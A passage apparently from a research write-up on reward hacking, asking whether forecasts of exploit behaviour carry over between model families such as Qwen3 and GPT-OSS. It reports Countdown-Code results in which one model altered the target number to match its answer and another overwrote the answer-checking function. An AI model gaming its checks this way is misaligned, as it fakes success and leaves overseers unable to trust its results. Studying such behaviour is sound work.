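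Forecasts may not carry over between model families either. Both of *SimHack*'s models belong to the Qwen3 family, and EleutherAI found that a tendency to exploit spreads across coding problems much less readily in Qwen3 models than in GPT-OSS. The kind of exploit can also differ between models, so a forecast fitted to one model could predict the wrong exploit for another. In *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning mostly changed the target number to match its own answer, while a 7-billion-parameter model that had first seen examples of exploits always overwrote the function that checks the answer.
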